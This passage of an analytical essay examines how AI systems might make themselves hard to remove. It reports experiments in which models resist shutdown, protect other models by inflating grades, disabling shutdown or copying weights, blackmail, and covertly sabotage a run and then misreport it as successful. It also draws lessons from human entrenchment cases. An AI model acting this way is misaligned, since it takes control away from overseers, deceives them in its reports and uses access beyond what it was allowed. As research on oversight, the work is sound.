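In another version of the test, the shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers, and Gemini, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, complied every time. A model that resisted shutdown for the sake of staying on should have resisted just as much at that point.

Gemini often seems to have misunderstood the situation. In 89% of the runs where it received the advance instruction but didn't comply at once, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare it to a player in an escape room who hears that picking up the key will end the game early and assumes this is another clue.

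BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small replication with o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 runs with clearer ones, though the true rate with the clearer instructions could still be as high as about 3%. Palisade's own clarified wording didn't eliminate the behaviour in every model. But Palisade's researchers agree that the models were mostly trying to complete their task, and say they never claimed otherwise.

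The two sides disagree about how reassuring this is. One critic, commenting on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's article, argued that an AI doesn't need a lasting wish to survive, because it could work out in each session that being switched off would stop it from finishing its task. Nanda replied that if the goal comes from the prompt, developers can add a rule that overrides it, which would be harder with a goal the model had in every context.

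Whether an AI has a reason to entrench itself depends a lot on whether its job ends. The maths problems took a few minutes, and models didn't resist stopping once they had finished. Scheduling a hospital's operations never ends, so an AI told to keep the operating theatres running might have a reason to avoid removal for as long as it held the post, even though the goal came from its instructions rather than its training. The hospital could tell it that shutdown always takes priority. That would cover an order to shut down, but it wouldn't obviously cover the AI's advice on whether to give the order.

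### Models that protect other models

Models sometimes protect other AI systems too. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight leading models in a fictional company. In some scenarios, the model had to grade another AI's work, knowing that the company would shut that AI down if its score was too low. In others, the model managed files that included the other AI's weights. The researchers never told the model to protect the other AI.

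All eight models tested sometimes protected another AI from shutdown by inflating its grades, disabling shutdown settings or copying its weights to another server. They did so more often for an AI they had worked with happily. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an AI it had a friendly relationship with in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to carry out tasks that would lead to a shutdown, calling them unethical and arguing that the other AI deserved an appeal.

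Models also protected themselves more when another AI was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials when it was alone and 31% when there was another AI. In a separate experiment, Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found larger increases, from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. In one of Potter's trials, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that the other AI would lose its partner. A fixed drive to survive should not depend so heavily on whether another AI is present.

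Models may protect other AI systems from shutdown because training them not to cause harm has made them reluctant to hurt any colleague, rather than out of loyalty to other machines. Potter and colleagues consider this explanation, and a replication published on LessWrong, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, is consistent with it. The replication repeated part of the experiment with a human employee in place of the AI. The four models it tested protected people who might lose their jobs about as much as they protected AI systems facing shutdown.

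Another of their possible explanations is that models imitate stories they have read. The fictional company in the tests was called OpenBrain, like the one in *AI 2027*, so a model that had read that scenario might have taken the name as a hint about its expected role.

The numbers are less stable than the general pattern. The replication's rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 points, and Potter's team also got different figures when it retested the model. More reasoning made Gemini more protective but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so.

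These results make asking a different AI a weaker defence against biased advice. If the hospital asked a second system to review its scheduler, and the two had worked together for years, the reviewer might inflate the scheduler's results to spare it the consequences of failing. The reviewer should have no history with the scheduler and preferably not know what will happen if the scheduler fails.

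### What newer tests found

Developers can train some of these behaviours away. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, while every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has scored 0% on the same test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did it. The company came to think that the behaviour originated in the model's initial training text and that later training had failed to remove it. Teaching Claude to reason about why an action is right worked better than showing it examples of the right action. Fictional stories about well-behaved AI also helped.

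A model that scores zero on one test of misbehavior may still misbehave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero after training on artificial scenarios similar to the test, but it still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike those scenarios. The same training might also explain why it gave way to almost any challenger in the role-swap test, though nobody seems to have checked.

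Tests that look more like ordinary work have found little scheming. The AI safety researcher Elstner describes a study that gave agents chances to preserve themselves or acquire resources in four realistic settings. The agents almost never did either, and the only exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at a rate of 3% in one setting. Prompts written to encourage independence and the pursuit of goals could raise the rates sharply, but wording taken from real products rarely did. In May 2026, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues reported in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* that Gemini models did not scheme unprompted when given the opportunity in Google's own research code.

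In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures by putting models in charge of a fictional research project that planned to remove part of another model's ability to describe itself. The model had already objected, unsuccessfully. In 11 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with the experiment, for example by making it run without having any effect. In one of these runs, it considered cancelling the job but expected the team to notice and restart it. It concluded that "the key, then, is to intervene subtly", and later reported that the job had completed successfully.

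That is the reasoning behind the fifth premise of the argument for deliberate entrenchment, that a quiet method is safer than open resistance. The scenario described the model as the team's technical lead in practice, a position it had earned through good work. But Gemini was trying to stop an experiment rather than its own removal, and in 12 of the 20 runs it said that it might be in a test. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 did anything covert, and only once. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking models by these rates, because they had refined the scenario on some of the models, including Gemini.

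Nearly all these tests look for discrete acts such as a threat, a copied file or a sabotaged run. A scheduler that slightly overstated the cost of migration every spring would pass nearly all of them, and only the role-swap test is designed to catch it.

### Giving a model less to lose

Developers can also try to make retirement less threatening. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training to shape Claude's values, includes the company's promise to keep the weights of its released models. According to Kahn, the document states that Anthropic will look for ways to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist. In November 2025, Anthropic also committed to interviewing models before retiring them and recording any preferences they express about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

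The promise would give a model that cared about its weights less reason to resist, and give one that objected to its replacement a legitimate way to say so. It doesn't reduce the reason to resist for a model that wants to stay in service, or whose goal depends on someone continuing to work on it. It might even backfire, because Kahn suggests that reading about such efforts could give Claude the idea that preventing deletion is important. The document doesn't tell Claude to protect itself or other models, however.

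### Encouraging people to rely on it

A model could also become harder to remove by making people need it. *DarkBench* (2025), by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, tested 14 models for manipulative habits of the kind found in badly designed websites. One category, user retention, covered attempts to make the user feel a sense of friendship, especially by pretending to be something a chatbot isn't. The behaviour was common, and Llama 3 70B showed it in 97% of the relevant conversations. The test prompts encouraged it, for example by having the user ask for companionship, so these figures are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

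Flattery can have a similar effect without any talk of friendship. Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

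Willingness to return is much weaker than dependence, but it would appear in a company's usage figures. Training on user approval could then reinforce the flattery, as it did with GPT-4o.

For Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated method to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might be undermining people's ability to think and act for themselves. Severe cases were rare. Claude seriously risked distorting someone's view of reality in about one conversation in 1,300. Signs of severe reliance, such as users feeling unable to get through the day without Claude, appeared in about one in 2,500. At that rate, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would have about 40,000 with signs of severe reliance.

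Users often sought this out themselves, asking Claude to make their decisions and accepting its answers with little resistance. They also tended to rate these conversations more highly than others. This is better evidence for emergent dependence than for a deliberate strategy by Claude. Because the study could not follow people over time, it provides clearer evidence of potential harm than of actual harm. It also covers only personal use, not use in organisations like the hospital.

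None of these studies varied whether the model was told it would be replaced. A more revealing experiment would give the same model the same users, tell it in half of the conversations that the company was about to replace it, and check whether it encouraged more reliance in those. If flattery and offers of friendship did not increase, they would probably be habits from training. If they increased when the model itself was about to be replaced, but not when another system was, a wish to stay in service would become a much more plausible explanation.

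## Officials and managers who made themselves hard to remove

Most experiments on language models end within hours, so they can't show what a system would do if it held the same post for years. Some people who held posts for decades made sure that their superiors could not easily dismiss them. Their careers show how deliberate entrenchment works and how hard it is to prove that it was deliberate.

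### Weber's replaceable officials

The German sociologist Max Weber argued in *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1921 and 1922, that people cannot do without a professional bureaucracy once they have one (Sager and Rosser, 2021, *Weberian Bureaucracy*). He reasoned that its work depends on trained specialists, and that if they stop working, amateurs can't easily deal with the chaos that follows. In the formula for the removal cost, v is high and T is long.

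But this protects the organisation, not the people at the top. In the extract reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, Weber notes that an occupying army can keep a country's officials at work and replace only the most senior ones. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck had spent years making his ministers dependent on him, and was surprised when they carried on calmly after he resigned. Weber also denied that being needed gives people power, since slave economies depended on slaves, who had none. Officials have power over politicians because they know more, and they increase this advantage by keeping their knowledge secret.

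An official who wants personal security therefore has to make the organisation depend on one particular person.

### A railway that suits its manager

Company managers can use their employer's money to make themselves hard to remove. Shleifer and Vishny's *Management Entrenchment* (1989) gives the example of a railway with spare cash. Its chief executive can upgrade the railway or pay the money out to the owners. If the chief executive is better at running railways than any likely successor, upgrading it makes the owners more dependent on that person.

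Their model has four steps. First, the manager chooses how much to invest, and the board allows it because it can't easily judge the plan. Second, the company can't get the money back. Third, the investment earns more under this manager than it would under a successor, and the gap widens as the investment grows. Fourth, the manager negotiates pay with a board that compares only future earnings because the money is already gone, so a wider gap lets the manager ask for more.

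Let a be the manager's ability, b the successor's lower ability, and B(I) the earnings per unit of ability from an investment of I. The company is worth a × B(I) − I before it pays the manager. The owners want to stop investing when the last dollar invested earns only one dollar. But the gap between what the company earns under the two managers, (a − b) × B(I), is still growing at that point, so the manager has a reason to keep investing.

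Suppose a is 10, b is 8 and B(I) is twice the square root of I, with money in millions of dollars. The manager is paid a quarter of the gap.

| | Upgrade the owners would choose | Larger upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100 million | $144 million |
| Earnings under the current manager | $200 million | $240 million |
| Earnings under the best successor | $160 million | $192 million |
| Gap between the two | $40 million | $48 million |
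| Manager's pay | $10 million | $12 million |
| Left for the owners after cost and pay | $90 million | $84 million |

The larger upgrade costs the owners $6 million and raises the manager's pay by $2 million. A manager who owns 1% of the shares loses only $60,000 on them, and would gain overall from the larger upgrade with any stake below a third of the company. Once the company has spent the money, the owners still earn more by keeping this manager than by hiring a successor.

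Spending on extra staff gives a manager little protection, because a successor can dismiss them. Personal loyalty protects a manager better. For example, the film director Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making films with Warner if its chief executive, Steve Ross, left. Shleifer and Vishny also describe a secretary who designs a filing system that nobody else can follow, much as the hospital's scheduler might write rules that only it can interpret.

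The model shows that managers can have a reason to entrench themselves, but not how often they act on it. Shleifer and Vishny accept that most investments that suit a manager's strengths are probably good for the owners too. They also admit that a simpler explanation, that managers just like the projects they choose, would be extremely difficult to disprove. Owners may also want some entrenchment. *Executive Compensation and the Optimality of Managerial Entrenchment* argues that entrenchment makes a promise of deferred pay believable, presumably because a manager who is hard to dismiss can expect to be there to collect it.

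### Robert Moses and the bondholders

Robert Moses never won an election to city office in New York, but according to his biographer, Robert Caro, he held power over public works there from 1924 to 1968. His strongest position was at the Triborough Bridge Authority, a public body that borrowed money to build a bridge and repaid it from tolls. In *The Power Broker III* (2021), a repost of part of a 1974 magazine series, Caro explains how Moses secured that position.

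By law, the authority had to close once it had repaid its bonds, and Moses would then lose control of the bridge. That day was approaching quickly, because by 1938 the bridge was collecting $2.9 million a year and owed only about $1.8 million a year on its debt.

In 1937 Moses drafted an amendment to the law. Its first section still required the authority to close after repaying its bonds, but a new sentence many pages later allowed it to issue new bonds to replace old ones. By replacing forty-year bonds in their thirty-ninth year, the authority could stay in debt indefinitely and never have to close.

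Moses also arranged for the authority to copy its legal powers into its contracts with bondholders. A legislature can repeal a law, but the US Constitution forbids states from passing laws that impair contracts. Once investors had bought the bonds, the state could take those powers back only if both Moses and the bondholders agreed.

During a dispute over hiring in 1938, Robert Moses threatened to call in the bondholders' lawyers. Mayor Fiorello LaGuardia replied that bondholders had no say in how the city ran its affairs. Moses wrote back, "I think you had better read the agreements and contracts." LaGuardia read them, consulted his own lawyers and dropped the subject.

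The contracts raised D because breaking them would have exposed the city to a lawsuit. Moses also lengthened T by building a staff of engineers who designed projects in advance, while the city had no comparable staff and no money to hire one. LaGuardia couldn't remove Moses from Triborough without proof of wrongdoing until Moses's term ended three years later. LaGuardia could have dismissed him as parks commissioner, which would also have removed him from some other authorities, but the mayor feared losing projects the city wanted.

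The best evidence of Moses's intent is where he put the new sentence. If he had expected legislators to accept a permanent authority, he could have said so in the first section. Reuben Lazarus, who drafted bills for LaGuardia, called the sentence "a gimmick" and plainly admired it. The contracts are weaker evidence, because lenders have their own reasons to want such promises. Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 563* still includes a promise to limit competing crossings until Triborough's bondholders are repaid.

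Caro writes that Moses changed the law mainly to raise money for new roads and parks. Annual toll income of $4.5 million could support $81 million of borrowing, but only if he kept control of the tolls. Staying in his post was therefore at least partly a means to another goal, as avoiding being unplugged is for the chess robot. *We Live in a Motorized Civilization* (Boeing, 2021) transcribes a 1974 reply in which Moses disputed Caro's portrait of him.

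Much of Robert Moses's security also came from being good at the job. According to Ballon and Jackson's *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (2015), the press and public admired him in the 1930s and 1940s, and LaGuardia doubted that anyone else could finish large projects without scandal before the next election. City Journal's *Robert Moses Reconsidered* questions whether he was ever as unstoppable as Caro suggests. He sometimes lost, as in 1940, when the state withdrew Triborough's right to build a bridge from Brooklyn to the southern tip of Manhattan.

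By the time of the 1964 World's Fair, Triborough was almost the only post Moses had left, according to the podcast 99% Invisible's *The Power Broker #12*. Friedman describes how the contracts still defeated Mayor John Lindsay's plan to spend Triborough's tolls on public transport. But in 1968 Governor Nelson Rockefeller merged Triborough into a regional transport authority. Chase Manhattan, the bank that represented the bondholders, was led by the governor's brother David and settled its lawsuit against the merger. The bondholders needed their money, which they could get without Moses. Caro writes that Moses had either misunderstood the governor or been cheated by him.

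### J. Edgar Hoover's files

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until he died in May 1972. According to legend, some of it well documented, he kept secret files on politicians and no president dared to dismiss him.

*The J. Edgar Hoover Official and Confidential File* (Theoharis and Schipper, 1990) is a guide to the files that survive from Hoover's office. They fill about 17,700 pages in 164 folders and include derogatory information on Eleanor Roosevelt, John F. Kennedy and other prominent people. Hoover kept them out of the FBI's central records, where Congress could have demanded them and senior officials could have read them. After his death, his secretary, Helen Gandy, destroyed a second set on his instructions.

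Gandy later testified that the papers she destroyed were personal. Theoharis doubts this because the eight folders Hoover moved out of that set a few months before he died all concerned official business. One described how to hide his approval of illegal break-ins. Time's FBI sources were also certain that Hoover had kept highly sensitive files.

The FBI's *J. Edgar Hoover's "Official & Confidential" Files* (2005) offers a more innocent explanation, that Hoover wanted to keep material he often used at hand and to prevent leaks that could ruin investigations and careers. Only he and Gandy had access to the files.

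People feared Hoover. According to Time's *Hoover's Political Spying for Presidents*, the White House aide John Ehrlichman testified that an official holding some of the FBI's wiretap records was afraid Hoover would send agents to break in and take them back. This evidence is second-hand, and it concerns the records rather than Hoover's job.

None of these accounts describes Hoover threatening to expose a president who wanted to dismiss him. He may not have needed to, because if presidents believed the files could ruin them, they would have judged D to be high whatever the files contained, and secrecy made that belief hard to check.

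Presidents also had ordinary reasons to keep Hoover. He was popular for much of his career and supplied the White House with political intelligence. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson exempted him from compulsory retirement at 70. Johnson might have done so out of fear, gratitude or a wish to avoid a public row. The surviving files show that Hoover collected and hid damaging material, but they don't show that he did so to keep his job.

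J. Edgar Hoover remained director of the FBI until he died in 1972. In 1976 Congress limited future directors to a single ten-year term. When a fixed term ends, the director leaves without anyone having to show that he is dangerous, so keeping damaging files on others gives him much less protection.

### Terry Childs and the only password

Terry Childs was the main network engineer for the city of San Francisco. *The People v. Terry Childs* (California Court of Appeal, 2013) describes how he gained sole control of the network that carried email and databases for most city departments. Several engineers had access at first, but by the spring of 2007 Childs had changed the passwords and moved the backup settings, and he refused to share access even with his assistant.

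He also stored the main devices' settings in memory that needed constant power, so restarting the devices to recover the password would have erased the settings. His sole access raised T, and storing the settings this way raised D.

Childs's manager, Herbert Tong, knew in 2007 that Childs had become a single point of failure. Tong said nothing, because he was under pressure to finish the network and feared that Childs would work less hard if he objected. When Childs went on leave, he gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said held the passwords. Tong returned it unopened to show that he hadn't used them.

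In July 2008 the city reassigned Childs. He first claimed to have no access, then gave false passwords, although he had the real ones and a backup in his bag. The police arrested him three days later. The city had no control of the network for 12 days, until he gave the passwords to the mayor. The network kept running, so v was low. But the city had to postpone a planned power cut that might have erased the settings, and it spent $866,000 on consultants and staff time.

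A jury convicted Childs and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Prosecutors argued that he had wanted job security. When colleagues were worried about layoffs, he had told one of them, "I have the keys to the kingdom." The day before the meeting, he had also disabled the last way to recover the password. The district attorney, Kamala Harris, said he had used the system "for his own benefit", according to CBS News' *Former SF Engineer Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*.

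Childs said the remark was a joke about his skill and that he was protecting the network from careless managers. Prosecutors replied that he had not given security as his reason at the time. But he did cite security in December 2007, when another department complained about how he stored its settings. Tong and that department's security officer agreed to let him disable password recovery there instead.

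The verdict doesn't establish why Childs denied access, because the crime required only that he did so knowingly and without permission. The evidence of motive is stronger than for Hoover, because Childs's remark about the layoffs linked his control of the network to his job. Connolly (2010) argues in *Childs Sentenced in SF FiberWAN Case, but Bosses Also Bear Blame* that his managers were also at fault.

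His strategy also failed. His sole control of the network protected him while Tong needed it finished, but it alarmed more senior managers and gave them a reason to move him.

### How an AI would differ

A hospital could start an isolated copy of its AI scheduler and ask it to explain the rules the original wrote, though the copy might lie or not know. San Francisco had no such option when Terry Childs withheld its network password. But copying also lets one model hold the same post in many places. If 500 cities had lost control of their networks on the same day, there might not have been enough consultants to help them, and T would have risen for all of them.

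An AI could also work much faster than Childs, who took more than a year to go from shared passwords to sole control, which gave his colleagues time to notice. An AI that managed the network could make the same changes in an afternoon, before a monthly review could catch them. But it couldn't build trust that quickly, and LaGuardia relied on Moses partly because he had seen Moses finish bridges.

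Concern for their careers can also restrain people. Shleifer and Vishny note that managers may hold back if entrenching themselves would put off other employers. *Managerial Entrenchment, Reputation Building and the Optimality of Short-Term Projects* finds that managers choose long-term projects to build a reputation. An AI doesn't apply for other jobs or fear prison. Its developer has a reputation to lose, but that restrains the AI only if the developer finds out what it is doing. An AI also has no salary to raise, so it would need another reason to stay. Shleifer and Vishny suggest that generous severance pay can make managers less keen to entrench themselves. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights might do the same for an AI.

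Overseers' biggest advantage is that they can keep much better records of an AI than of a human official. If they save an AI's weights and the information it had, they can give it the same decision many times and change only whether it faces replacement. Nobody can test in this way whether Moses would have written the same clause in 1937 if his job had been safe. Overseers would need to store those records where the AI couldn't reach them, because an AI with access to its own logs could delete them in seconds, whereas Gandy took weeks to destroy Hoover's papers.

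## Banks that became too big to fail

Robert Moses and Terry Childs each used their position to make it awkward to dismiss them. A large bank can also make money from being hard to remove. If its failure would damage the whole economy, lenders expect the government to rescue it, so they charge it less interest. Banks are therefore an unusual case in which economists can try to estimate what the protection is worth and study whether banks deliberately sought it.

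In this case, removing a bank means letting it fail and leaving its lenders to bear the losses. Regulators are the overseers, and the removal cost C is mostly the harm to everyone else. The International Monetary Fund calls such banks "too important to fail" because size is only part of the problem. IMF (2014) also lists a lack of substitutes, which lengthens T, and connections with other banks, which raise D because one failure can bring down others. Complex banks also take longer to wind up.

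### How an expected rescue saves money

Suppose that a bank has a 1% chance of failing in any year, and that its lenders would lose 40% of their money if it did. The lenders need an extra 0.4% a year in interest to cover that risk. If they think there is a 75% chance that the government would repay them in full, they need only 0.1%. On $500 billion of debt, that difference of 0.3 percentage points saves the bank $1.5 billion a year.

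Economists call this an implicit guarantee, because no law or contract promises the rescue. The bank doesn't have to ask for the guarantee or threaten anyone. It can use what it saves on borrowing to offer cheaper loans than its rivals and grow, which makes a rescue more likely and its own borrowing cheaper still.

The guarantee also makes it cheaper for the bank to be reckless. If the bank's chance of failure doubled to 2%, lenders who expected no rescue would charge it another $2 billion a year, while lenders who still put the chance of a rescue at 75% would charge only another $0.5 billion. The bank can therefore become more dangerous and harder to remove at the same time.

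### Continental Illinois

Continental Illinois was the seventh-largest bank in the United States when it nearly collapsed in 1984. According to the FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, a history by the agency that insures American bank deposits, the bank's managers set out in the mid-1970s to make it one of the country's biggest lenders to business. Its assets more than doubled in five years, to $45 billion, and analysts praised it. Then in July 1982 a small Oklahoma bank called Penn Square failed, and it emerged that Continental had bought $1 billion of its loans, many of them nearly worthless.

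Regulators urged Continental's directors to change its management and its lending. According to William Isaac, who ran the FDIC at the time, the directors replied that this would be the end of the bank and "you will be to blame". Isaac said later that it would have taken nerve to insist, because nobody knew what would happen if one of the world's biggest banks failed. The directors may have believed their warning. Either way, it made intervention look riskier, and the regulators backed off.

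In May 1984 rumours of bankruptcy set off a run on Continental by foreign depositors. Within days the bank had to borrow $3.6 billion from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Sixteen banks arranged another $4.5 billion in loans, but the run continued. The FDIC then promised to protect all of Continental's depositors and general creditors, although the law insured deposits only up to $100,000. After looking for a buyer for two months, the FDIC assumed $4.5 billion of bad loans and put in $1 billion of new capital. The rescue eventually cost the FDIC about $1.1 billion.

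Regulators mainly feared that Continental's failure would bring down other banks. Almost 2,300 banks had money in Continental, and by the FDIC's count 66 of them had more there than their entire equity, the cushion that absorbs a bank's losses. Congressional staff objected that the count overstated the danger because it ignored deposit insurance and whatever a liquidator could recover. Isaac answered that the small banks would still have lost more than $1 billion, enough to make some of them fail. Even with access to the banks' accounts, officials could not agree on how much damage a failure would do.

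Nothing in this history suggests that Continental grew in order to become too big to fail. Its managers wanted market share, and the smaller banks' dependence on it looks like a by-product. The rescue protected depositors and lenders but, as with Weber's bureaucracies, not the people in charge. Regulators replaced the managers and the board, and shareholders lost almost everything.

### What the guarantee was worth

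Later in 1984 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, told Congress that regulators could not close any of the 11 largest banks and simply pay off its insured depositors. In *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, O'Hara and Shaw (1990) measured how bank shares responded by comparing each bank's return with the return predicted by its usual relationship to the market. Protected banks gained an average of 1.3% on the day of the testimony, while the median return for other banks was −0.22%. Banks just below the cutoff lost the most.

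Investors were reacting to a list in the *Wall Street Journal*, which differed from the Comptroller's. So a bank could benefit because investors believed it was protected, whether or not the regulators agreed.

Regulators want a large bank's lenders to doubt that it would be rescued, so that they watch its risks. But when the bank is about to fail, a rescue often looks less damaging than letting it collapse, and lenders know this in advance. In 2008 the US government helped rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns, then let the larger Lehman Brothers fail. The panic that followed pushed governments into so many rescues that, in the IMF's view, they left little doubt that they would step in again. Overseers who promise to switch off a dangerous AI whatever the consequences could find it just as hard to be believed.

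The IMF estimated how much less the most important banks paid to borrow because they were considered too big to fail, and how much this saved the largest international ones.

| Region | Funding advantage in 2013 | Value to the largest international banks, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 15 basis points | $15–70 billion |
| Japan | 25–60 basis points | $25–110 billion |
| United Kingdom | 20–60 basis points | $20–110 billion |
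| Euro area | 60–90 basis points | Up to $90–300 billion |

In *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014), Congress's auditors at the GAO used 42 statistical models to compare the borrowing costs of American banks with $1 trillion in assets and those with $10 billion. In all 42 models, the larger banks borrowed more cheaply in 2008 and 2009. In more than half, they paid more than the smaller banks from 2011 to 2013. But when GAO assumed that banks were as risky as they had been in the crisis, the larger banks' advantage tended to return.

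That roughly matches the arithmetic. In the example above, if the chance of failure falls from 1% to 0.1%, the saving falls from 30 basis points to 3, even though lenders still see a 75% chance of a rescue. A small advantage in calm years is therefore weak evidence that the guarantee has gone.

After 2008, governments made large banks hold more capital, supervised them more closely and planned how to close them in an orderly way. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found in its draft *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020) that the funding advantage had fallen since 2012 but was still at least as high as before the crisis. The advantage tended to be lower where governments had carried out more of the reforms. In the final version (2021), the FSB concluded that the reforms had reduced the incentive to take excessive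 risks, but acknowledged that its evidence was indirect because few banks had gone through the new procedures.

*Analysing funding costs advantages using European primary market bond yield spreads* (Bednarek and Roling, 2021) examined nearly 75,000 bonds issued between 2000 and 2019 and found no evidence that the most important banks borrowed more cheaply after adjusting for risk. Studies disagree partly because big banks differ from small ones in many ways, so researchers have to guess what a big bank would have paid to borrow if nobody expected a rescue.

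### Paying extra to cross the line

None of this shows that any bank tried to become too big to fail. The best evidence on intent comes from mergers. If banks value the protection, they should pay more for an acquisition that makes them big enough to expect it.

Brewer and Jagtiani (2011), in *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-to-Fail*, tested this with 406 American bank mergers from 1991 to 2004. They measured the premium, which is how far the buyer's offer exceeded the target's market value shortly before the announcement. They compared premiums in mergers that took the buyer past $100 billion in assets with premiums in mergers where the buyer was already that large or the combined bank remained smaller. They allowed for the banks' riskiness, growth, relative size and location, among other things.

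Eight mergers took banks over the too-big-to-fail threshold, including Norwest's purchase of Wells Fargo in 1998. Brewer and Jagtiani estimate that the buyers paid at least $15 billion extra to cross it, about two-thirds of the total premium in those deals. Investors seem to have approved. Around the announcement, the combined value of the two banks rose by 5.6% more than market movements would predict, compared with 0.35% for mergers that stayed below the threshold. When a buyer already above it bought a smaller bank, the combined value fell slightly.

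This comparison is far more informative than a bank's size alone. A bank that simply wanted to grow should have been as willing to pay extra to go from $150 billion to $200 billion as to go from $80 billion to $130 billion. That banks paid extra only for the latter suggests they valued crossing the threshold itself.

The figures are fragile, though, partly because they rest on eight deals. When Brewer and Jagtiani measured the premium as a percentage of the target's share price, which stops the largest deals from dominating, the result only just passed a lenient statistical test. It disappeared when they defined protected banks as the 11 largest instead of using a $100 billion cutoff. Regulators had never announced that cutoff, and the researchers chose it after trying several others. Their higher estimate of the extra payment, $23.8 billion, slightly exceeds the entire premium the buyers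 paid, which would leave nothing for cost savings or any other benefit of the merger.

A bank might also have been buying other things. A $100 billion bank was typically a national rather than regional business, with more power over prices and more influence in Washington. Brewer and Jagtiani mention both possibilities. They controlled for some of the savings that come with size, but we can't tell from a merger price why the buyer was willing to pay it. Executives may also just enjoy running a bigger bank, an explanation Shleifer and Vishny found hard to rule out for managers' pet projects. Records of what executives told their boards would help identify the motive, but the study has only prices.

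If the banks wanted protection, it was probably so they could borrow cheaply, since Continental's managers had lost their jobs despite the rescue. This would still count as deliberate entrenchment, because the borrowing is cheap only if regulators are unlikely to let the bank fail. The merger study makes that motive plausible for some of the eight buyers but doesn't establish it for any of them.

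### Credit Suisse and the plan nobody used

The plans for closing large banks were supposed to bring C down. Regulators would take control of a failing bank over a weekend and make its shareholders and bondholders absorb the losses, and its branches would open as usual on Monday. *Twelve years after the financial crisis* (2021), an article on the reforms, warned of important gaps involving banks that operate in several countries, the supply of cash during the process, and politics.

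The plans were tested two years later, in March 2023, when customers were pulling their money out of Credit Suisse, one of about 30 banks that regulators considered important to the global financial system. Swiss regulators had a plan for the bank's failure, but on March 19 the government instead announced that UBS, its larger Swiss rival, would buy it for 3 billion francs. The state offered to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses, and the central bank provided emergency loans. Holders of about 16 billion francs of one type of bond lost their entire investment, while shareholders, who normally lose first, received the purchase price.

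The Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that winding up the bank under the plan would have been legal but would have caused considerable economic damage. The Financial Stability Board concluded that October that the plan could have been carried out. Both may be right. A plan that would probably work makes removing a bank easier, but not as much as one that regulators have seen work. With markets about to open, few officials would want to be the first to try an untested plan.

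Credit Suisse lost its independence, and its owners lost most of their money, because a competitor, UBS, could take over its business in a weekend. UBS is now much larger, and Switzerland has no other bank of comparable size that could take over UBS. The United States had a similar experience in 2008, when the government supported JPMorgan's purchases of Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual. If overseers dealt with a suspect AI by giving its work to the market leader, they could remove the first system quickly but find the second much harder to remove.

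### An AI has customers instead of lenders

An AI doesn't borrow money, but its customers could respond to the same expectation. The shipping company in the earlier example disbanded its fallback team because a failure seemed too unlikely to justify the cost. Similarly, a company that thinks its AI is too important for any government to switch off has less reason to pay for a backup. As companies that reason this way cancel their backups, a shutdown order would do more damage, so the government really would be less likely to give one.

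As with the banks, nobody has to make a threat. A misaligned AI could encourage the process just by telling customers, perhaps truthfully, that a shutdown was very unlikely.

Regulators can measure a bank's importance more easily than an AI's. Banks publish their assets and debts, so regulators can identify the largest ones and require them to hold extra capital, which means that being important costs a bank money. An AI's importance lies in software connections, working habits and skills that people have let lapse, none of which appear on a balance sheet. Counting the Pentagon's Claude users would not have revealed that parts of Maven depended on workflows built with Claude. Outsiders also have no bond market they could use to try to estimate how likely people think a shutdown is.

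Replacing the decision-makers is also harder with an AI system than with a bank. At Continental, regulators could dismiss the people who had made the bad decisions and keep the tellers, the accounts and the branches. In an AI system, the same weights contain whatever goals the model has and the skills that make it useful. Overseers could try to retrain the model, but they would need to know that they had changed its goals and not just how it behaves when watched.

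## Poison pills, dead man's switches and other built-in costs of removal

The harm that Continental Illinois's failure would have done to other banks was a by-product of its business. Some people have deliberately arranged for their own removal to do damage, which raises D in the formula for the removal cost. Company boards can do this openly and legally, but an employee who does it secretly may go to prison.

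### How a poison pill works

A hostile takeover is one way to remove a company's managers. The bidder buys shares without the board's agreement, then uses the votes to replace the board. A poison pill, formally a shareholder rights plan, makes this very expensive. If one buyer's stake crosses a threshold, every other shareholder gets the right to buy new shares at a deep discount. The threshold is now typically 10–15% (Anderson, 2026, *The Evolution of the Poison Pill*).

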